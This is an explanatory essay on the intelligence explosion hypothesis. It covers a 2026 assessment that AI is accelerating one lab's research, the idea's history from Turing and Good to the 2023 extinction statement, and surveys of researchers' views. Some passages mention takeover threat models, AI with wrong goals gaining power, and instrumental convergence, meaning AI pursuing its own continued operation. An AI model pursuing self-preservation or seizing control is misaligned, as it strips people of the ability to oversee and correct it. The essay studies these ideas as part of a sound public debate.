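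METR thinks that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. Employees told METR that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to model training by itself, though they saw signs that it might soon.

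The 80% is a judgement, and it is much less certain than the acceleration itself. AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in ability with Mythos (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

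OpenAI's results give only weak support for a general acceleration. On OpenAI's version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but part of the difference may come from using different versions of the index and different periods.

METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness. METR also has little confidence in its finding that there will be no major bottleneck in the next year, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

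METR's report originally ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used Anthropic's models for free and depends on companies for future access.

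Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell AI, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. Such a company may want its progress to look fast, but it may also want to stay below the thresholds in its own safety policy. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

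### What forecasters conclude

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow progress. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

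Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so their forecast doesn't independently confirm that speed-up. If the estimate is much too high, much of the reason for the change disappears. Still, the evidence changed the views of people who had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

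### Has an explosion started?

Doubling the pace is a large change, but it doesn't meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires years of advances to take months or less. At twice the old pace, two years of progress take one year. Fitting them into three months would require eight times the old pace.

The start of an explosion would be visible earlier than that, because equal gains would take less and less time as a result of AI, without faster growth in staff or compute. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 15 points in six months. If AI has given research a single boost, each further gain of 15 points will also take six months. If the feedback loop is strengthening, the next gain might take four months and the one after that less than three. Gains of this size are hard to time precisely. Different analyses of the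 same scores put the current pace at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, so it could easily take another year or more to tell these cases apart.

Nobody has publicly shown such a series. METR's evidence covers about a year of faster progress at one company, and the recent increases in some growth rates could be the start of the series or noise.

Machines now do a substantial part of AI research, and METR's assessment is evidence, though uncertain and partly secret, that this has made progress faster. This gives the first step in Good's argument some empirical support, but there is still none for his further claim that each improvement would bring on the next until machines far surpassed people. Critics were therefore being fair about the explosion itself when they wrote in December 2025 that the hypothesis had gone sixty years without empirical support, although for most of that time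 no machine could do AI research, so nobody could have tested what would happen once one did.

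## Who discussed the hypothesis before 2023?

For most of its history, the intelligence explosion hypothesis was untestable and few people discussed it. Several founders of artificial intelligence were among them, so the idea came from within the field. Researchers then largely left it to novelists, futurists and a handful of academics for several decades.

### The founders

Turing came close to the idea in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He imagined machines improving their thinking by talking to each other, but did not mention machines designing better machines. Probably few researchers knew the text before 1996, when the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed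 it in a series for hard-to-find documents.

Good had made his argument before his 1965 paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and then one with that of a baby. People would educate the second machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, which he explained in a note meant development far faster than in any science before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. His 1962 wording is closer than his 1965 wording to the newer definition of an intelligence explosion, which depends on the pace of progress. One of the book's editors added the objection that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress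 on them.

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the best-known AI researchers of his generation, made a similar prediction in September 1966. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky thought existing programs were not quite smart enough to improve themselves substantially, but that once people had devised programs that could, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) quoted him making a more specific prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. It would reach genius level within a few months, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable. Minsky's latest date for the first machine was therefore 1978, the same year as Good's guess. No such machine had appeared by then, which probably did not help the idea's reputation.

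In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. In Michie's summary, which Müller and Bostrom quote, about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the rest thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. The question was about takeover rather than an intelligence explosion, but mainstream researchers were already divided over this closely related subject.

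Ray Solomonoff also belonged to the mainstream. He spent the whole summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, according to the biographical article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he set out the speed explosion. He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and expected that AI able to improve itself would follow five to ten years later.

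These people were few and mostly academics, but they hardly formed a group. They made their predictions years apart, often where other researchers would not feel obliged to reply, such as in a radio talk, a popular magazine and a book of scientific speculations. Chalmers writes that Good was an eminent academic but that people largely failed to appreciate his article at the time.

### Writers, futurists and new institutes

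The idea reached a wider public through Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and said he was giving dates to avoid being accused of always putting the event thirty years ahead. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* became a bestseller.

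A few academics also took part. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote books about superhuman machines in 1988 and 1998. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised symposia on the subject at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Chalmers was a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s, and in his reply to critics he recalls thinking he had come up with the idea of an intelligence explosion himself. AI researchers must have seldom discussed the idea, his account suggests, if a student in a university AI laboratory could believe it was his own. He later decided that he had probably picked it up from others, since he had read Moravec. He first met the word "singularity" in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website.

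Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gives a chronology of the organisations that followed. The Singularity Institute started in California in 2000 to build a "friendly" AI of human or greater ability. It later described its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2006 Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference under the Singularity Institute's auspices. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. That year the Singularity Institute also gave up its conference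 and changed its name to MIRI.

Most of the people who discussed the hypothesis in this period were not mainstream AI researchers. As Chalmers complained in 2010, most of the discussion took place outside universities. The Oxford and Cambridge centres belonged to universities, but the Singularity Institute did not, and novelists, inventors and investors were also prominent. The usual description of the participants as "a small group of academics" is therefore inaccurate.

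The conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to classify because they drew AI researchers from outside the mainstream of the field. Müller and Bostrom describe those who pursued general AI directly as "a small minority" and say that most researchers worked on specific problems, with general AI only a distant guiding idea. Müller and Bostrom hosted the 2012 AGI conference in Oxford and a smaller one on the risks of general AI, which together drew 111 participants. The vast majority of those at the AGI conference did technical work, so they were AI researchers by any ordinary standard, but unlike their colleagues, they thought the field should return to its original goal.

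### The AAAI panel

Mainstream AI researchers first formally examined the hypothesis in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional bodies. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs and several of the most prominent researchers of the time. They talked by email and phone for months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs picked Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

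One of the panel's three subgroups reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. The panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records "overall skepticism" about an explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Some panelists wanted more research to better define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish kinds of accelerating intelligence. The subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to shorter-term problems such as privacy and malicious uses of AI.

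These recommendations fit together badly, because if the idea still needed a proper definition, it was too early to reassure the public about it. Horvitz and Selman refer to a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but don't give it. The closest they come is commenting that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. The panel is therefore good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it offers almost no argument that anyone could check.

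David McAllester, a computer scientist who led the panel's discussion of long-term control, did not share this scepticism. He thought it was inevitable that machines would eventually design better versions of themselves. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes an account of a conversation in which he said this could happen within a couple of decades.

The programme of IJCAI (2009), a leading AI conference, includes an hour-long session in July at which six panelists presented the panel's discussions. Pueyo quotes a fuller summary of the study, which urges AI researchers to take the lead on ethical questions "and not leave it to others!" So a group of leaders in mainstream AI discussed the intelligence explosion for several months, doubted that it would happen, and recommended that people concentrate on other things.

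In an undated set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and that the panelists found them too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He gives the main reason as computers beginning to see and hear, after researchers had tried for more than fifty years to make them do so. Deep learning had made this possible after many researchers had given up on neural networks. The change he describes was about the pace of AI in general, and he reports no agreement about what to do.

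### Philosophers take it up

Chalmers developed his 2010 paper from a talk he gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He wanted to interest academic philosophers and scientists in the subject, and he partly succeeded. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses, whose authors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By Chalmers's count, about four of the articles fully endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven others were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were completely sceptical.

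On the same count, six of the eight AI researchers were supporters or sympathisers. The AAAI panel had leaned towards scepticism in 2009, about three years before the responses appeared, and much of the difference probably comes from who took part. The eight included Kurzweil, a well-known proponent of the singularity, and people who write for a symposium on the subject are probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues.

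Chalmers complained that four of the seven outright sceptics barely engaged with his arguments. Two contributors thought people should spend their time on other problems. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1% chance of an explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which suggests he thought fewer than that were.

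The scholarly collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (copyright 2012, but often cited as 2013) included both supporters and critics. It reprinted the AAAI panel's findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In another chapter, two Singularity Institute researchers, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), argued that people tend to underestimate the chance of events that can come about in many different ways, and that an intelligence explosion is such an event. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that an explosion would come within a few decades if trends continued. By then academics were publishing on the subject, though mostly in philosophy journals and special collections rather than at the main AI conferences.

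### What changed in 2014 and 2015

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, recalls that around 2007 people dismissed worries about AI as coming from "random Internet crackpots". That became much harder to say in 2014. In April, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, published an article warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in July and became another bestseller. In October, the entrepreneur Elon Musk said AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes the media attention that followed.

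Bostrom covered the subject at length and in enough detail that critics could argue with his account. He also moved the discussion towards risk. A machine much more capable than people could be dangerous however gradually it arrived, so readers no longer had to decide whether an explosion was likely before taking an interest.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation whose founders and advisers included scientists and company executives, published an open letter calling research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely. Many recognised AI experts signed it. An accompanying document on research priorities discussed AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, and stated that few researchers would argue with great confidence that the chance of building it was negligible. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a research programme.

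A researcher who thought the intelligence explosion was nonsense could still sign the letter out of a belief that AI should be reliable, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for the hypothesis. But the letter did make it respectable for mainstream researchers to work on the safety of advanced AI. The signers included the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. One of them, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral dissertation on machine superintelligence.

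### Dismissals and replies

Newspapers and magazines often contrasted worried celebrities with unworried experts. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. He quoted AI researchers, including Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought the popular fears confused intelligence with autonomy. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared these fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni and Ng had both sat on the AAAI panel.

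Alexander in turn listed ten living researchers with strong academic or industrial records who had spoken of a coming singularity or of serious risk from superintelligent AI. They included Russell, McAllester, Legg, Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The list disproves the claim that no real expert took the subject seriously, but ten names from a large field can't show what most researchers thought. Alexander doubted that there were two hostile camps, because the sceptics he read mostly said that human-level AI was far away and that nobody should ban AI research, and he agreed with both points.

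In March 2016, at Etzioni's request, the AAAI surveyed 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. The survey's only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it to take more than 25 years, and 20 answered never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

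In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected to Etzioni's interpretation of the poll, which had not asked about any threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted him among the unworried. Russell and Dafoe argued that a danger can deserve attention long before it arrives, as climate change does, and that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

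Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, since a question about dates can't show whether people are worried. Their alternative headline isn't well supported either, because "more than 25 years" could mean 30 years or 3,000. The poll is even weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, since superintelligence could come from decades of steady work. They also went too far in defending earlier thinkers when they wrote that, to their knowledge, Turing, Good, Minsky and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had never called superintelligent AI imminent. If Darrach quoted Minsky correctly, Minsky came very close to doing so in 1970.

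Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still disagreed on many details. Inverse reported that he thought it reasonable, but not urgent, to consider malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years. He and Russell therefore disagreed less about whether superintelligence might ever be dangerous than about when people should start preparing for it.

The sharpest dismissal came in September 2016 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that Horvitz had conceived, according to GeekWire. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* stated that, unlike in films, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Five of the report's 17 authors had been on Horvitz's AAAI panel.

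Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He likened this to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument for the claim in the report and suspected "tribalism", a wish to defend the field against what its members saw as attacks.

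Russell may have read too much into one sentence about film robots in a study that looked only 15 years ahead. Such private doubts were also not new. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. But Russell's complaint is fair, because leading researchers publicly rejected a possibility without explaining why. Leading researchers had done the same in the interim report of 2009.

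Russell also answered Ng. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He added that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and universities were spending heavily on more capable AI. The article came from his book *Human Compatible*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the book as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about, though it shows this only for Russell.

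### Research agendas that left out extinction

Technical work on AI safety had grown by 2020, but researchers rarely wrote openly about the most extreme outcomes. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), AI researchers Critch and Krueger said they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI (roughly, a threat to humanity's survival) at length.

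Critch and Krueger's point was about explicit discussion of existential risk. They list five earlier safety agendas, including one about aligning superintelligence with human interests, but researchers could study how to make a system follow its instructions or accept being switched off without saying that failure might kill everyone. They noted that there had been a lot of thinking about existential risk, but that much of it was informal, non-technical or framed in other terms. They also thought such risk could come from AI well short of human-level general intelligence, so their own agenda didn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

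From 2015 to 2022, well-known mainstream researchers argued about superintelligence in magazines, signed letters about it and answered polls, but few mainstream researchers made it an explicit subject of their technical papers.

### 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. People took his change of view unusually seriously because he had done much to create the neural networks behind the new systems.

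Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cryptocraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* names signatories from academia, industry and politics, including Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a member of the US Congress and a former president of Estonia.

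Not everyone in the field agreed with them. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, had long argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes a backlash from critics who called the warnings hysteria and science fiction. It calls one of their questions reasonable, which is how far the public should trust people whose careers depend on AI or on protecting others from it.

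The statement also doesn't mention an intelligence explosion. People could sign it because they feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, without believing that AI would ever rapidly improve itself. The signatures show that by 2023 leading researchers were concerned about extinction, but not how many of the signatories accepted Good's argument.

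## What do AI researchers say when they are asked?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys give the intelligence explosion a real chance, but more of them doubt it than expect it. In an October 2023 survey, 29% thought the argument for it was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it was unlikely to be, and 24% gave it about even odds. Only 299 people answered that question, and that was before AI systems were doing much AI research. Still, surveys are better evidence of what the field thinks than open letters are, because they also reach people who would never sign a letter.

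### The step from human-level AI to superintelligence

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. They asked people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that within two years and within thirty years of that point there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The table gives the median answers.

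| Group | Replies | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
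| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on which groups were surveyed. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were already committed to pursuing it, supplied 42% of the replies. The most cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion, although there were only 29 of them, and they put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at 50% at most. All four groups thought a leap to superintelligence within two years was improbable.

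Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, replied that the questionnaire was biased and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many others declined for the same reason, the results overstate support. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then responded. The two from the most cited group expected HLMI sooner than their colleagues did, which is mildly reassuring, but three people are too few to show whether the results are biased.

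### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked much larger samples of researchers about the argument itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these surveys, which went to authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. The group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* went to authors from the same two conferences, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* added three more conferences and a journal.

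All three surveys presented participants with the same argument. The argument was that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. This feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Participants then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct by choosing one of five probability ranges.

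| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June | June–August | October |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies to the survey | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers to this question | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
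| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

In every survey, more people chose one of the two lower ranges (46% to 49%) than one of the two higher ones (29% to 33%). The median answer, which people usually quote, was "about even" each time, so it doesn't show this lean towards doubt. The small changes between surveys don't mean much, since a sample of 299 has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

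It is also unclear what people who agreed were agreeing to. The argument is bold in that it covers technology as a whole, including things like factories and drug trials that are hard to speed up. Someone who expected an explosion only in AI software could reasonably have answered "unlikely". But the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, which makes it easy to accept.

These views hardly changed, while forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed a lot. The surveys after 2013 define HLMI more strictly, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' minds about when machines would match people,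 but not about what would happen after that.

### How even odds fit with one chance in ten

In two other questions, participants assumed that HLMI would exist and gave probabilities for what would follow. One was about the pace of technology in general, and the other about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The table gives the median answers for 2023.

| | Answers | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
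|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The medians in 2016 and 2022 were the same, except that in 2016 the last figure was 50%.

At first sight, 10% looks inconsistent with even odds for the explosion argument. The difference can't be entirely due to different people answering the two questions. That was the case in 2023, when AI Impacts assigned each participant only one of the three questions. But in 2016 and 2022, the three questions received more answers in total than there were participants, so some people must have answered more than one, and the medians were still the same.

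A researcher can give all three answers without contradicting herself because the questions differ. For example, she might give a 50% chance to a tenfold speed-up within five years of HLMI and think it equally likely to come in any of those years. The chance that it comes in the first two years is then two fifths of 50%, or 20%. If she also thinks that only half of these early speed-ups would make machines vastly better at every profession by the end of the second year, her answer to the last question is 10%. I doubt that many participants reasoned this way.

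The median researcher thought it probable that within thirty years technology would improve about ten times as fast and machines would be vastly better than people at every profession, but expected both to take much longer than two years. That is closer to a long acceleration than to a sudden leap. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, concludes that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but thought there was a substantial chance of one.

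The answers also varied widely around the median. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, the middle half of the probabilities given for vastly better machines within two years ranged from 1% to 25%. The question counts machines as vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that only matched people at every job, but for a thousandth of the cost, would qualify. The median probability for superintelligence in the usual sense might therefore be below 10%.

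### What their other answers imply

Researchers also answered survey questions about what drives AI progress. Their answers give an indirect view of how they think the feedback loop would work. In 2022, the median answers were that there would have been 25% less progress if half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the previous decade, and 60% less if the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold.

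If halving the effort leaves three quarters of the progress, doubling it should give about a third more. In the growth model, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, far below the 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example, so researchers apparently believe that extra colleagues add much less than that example assumes. Even with a λ of 0.4, about 260 times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, and an automated laboratory might have thousands of times as many. A large initial speed-up therefore remains possible, though a low λ makes it harder for the acceleration to sustain itself.

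This calculation extrapolates far beyond the answers. People asked to imagine losing half their colleagues aren't considering the effect of millions of artificial ones, and the hypothetical laboratory would also need computers for its experiments. In 2023, an unexpectedly large number of participants answered these questions with exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood them.

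### Assent and attention

All these questions measure how far researchers accept an idea once somebody raises it. The claim that mainstream researchers don't discuss the intelligence explosion is about how much they think or talk about it without prompting. The two can differ, because a person can accept many ideas that never come up at work.

A survey from University College London comes closer to measuring how much attention researchers give to existential risk. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers in an open-ended question what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by contrast, 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction.

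The two results are compatible. Suppose that a hundred researchers each think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood the world with false information. All of them would put the probability of extinction at 5% if asked, but they may well all name false information as their biggest worry. The open question allows each person only one biggest worry, so the answers leave out risks that people take seriously but rank second or third. The closed question has the opposite fault, since someone who had never considered the subject before can still answer with a number.

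The AI Impacts survey contains evidence for this explanation. In 2023, 1,345 participants rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. More than 30% chose one of those answers for every scenario, including those in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful. Many researchers evidently think such scenarios deserve concern, even if they don't rank them first.

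Participants also read Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, but that was up from about 8% in 2016. Researchers' opinion of the explosion argument did not change over those seven years.

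In 2025, Severin Field, who later took part in the interviews with 25 researchers, surveyed 111 AI experts on their knowledge of AI safety. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This idea, among the most basic in the literature on superintelligence, is that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, but their lack of concern could be either a cause or a result of not having read the arguments.

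Researchers report more interest when asked directly how much they have thought about advanced AI. In 2016, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". In 2023, about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the questionnaire described as having a particular interest in the subject. So a minority followed the subject closely, and many others had at least formed a view. None of these questions, including the open one, measured how often researchers discuss an intelligence explosion. The 3% is only indirect evidence of this, because a person can worry about extinction without believing in an explosion.

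### Who answers

The most common criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that people worried about AI are more likely to respond. About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 didn't reply, so this could affect the results. If researchers who found the explosion argument likely were twice as willing to take part as everyone else, the true share who found it likely would be about 17% instead of the reported 29%.

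AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's lead author Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Participants received $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few people can have left because they objected to the questions. In 2022 the group tried different combinations of logos on the invitations, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates.

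Grace's best argument is that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because of strong feelings about AI risk, so the argument is persuasive about extinction. AI Impacts doesn't report the same check for the explosion questions, where it would be just as useful. The completion rate was also much lower in 2022, at 73%.

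For the 2023 survey, the researchers looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Seniority made little difference to opinions on extremely bad outcomes. The shortage of people from industry matters more here, because people at the companies building the most capable models are best placed to see how much AI is speeding up research. A survey dominated by academics may miss what those people know and any enthusiasm they have for their own products.

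The University College London survey is larger but not obviously more representative. Grace points out that its response rate was 4%, that outsiders can't check how its organisers chose whom to contact, and that the organisers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She is defending her own survey against a rival, but her concerns are reasonable. Still, these problems would have to have distorted the result enormously for the true figure to be close to a majority when the survey found 3%.

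Some researchers refuse to answer surveys on principle, as Dreyfus did. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to say why. Only twelve of the tens of thousands of people contacted used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One worry was that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems.

### Wording and guesswork

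Small changes in a question can move the answers by decades. The 2023 survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The questions are nearly the same, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

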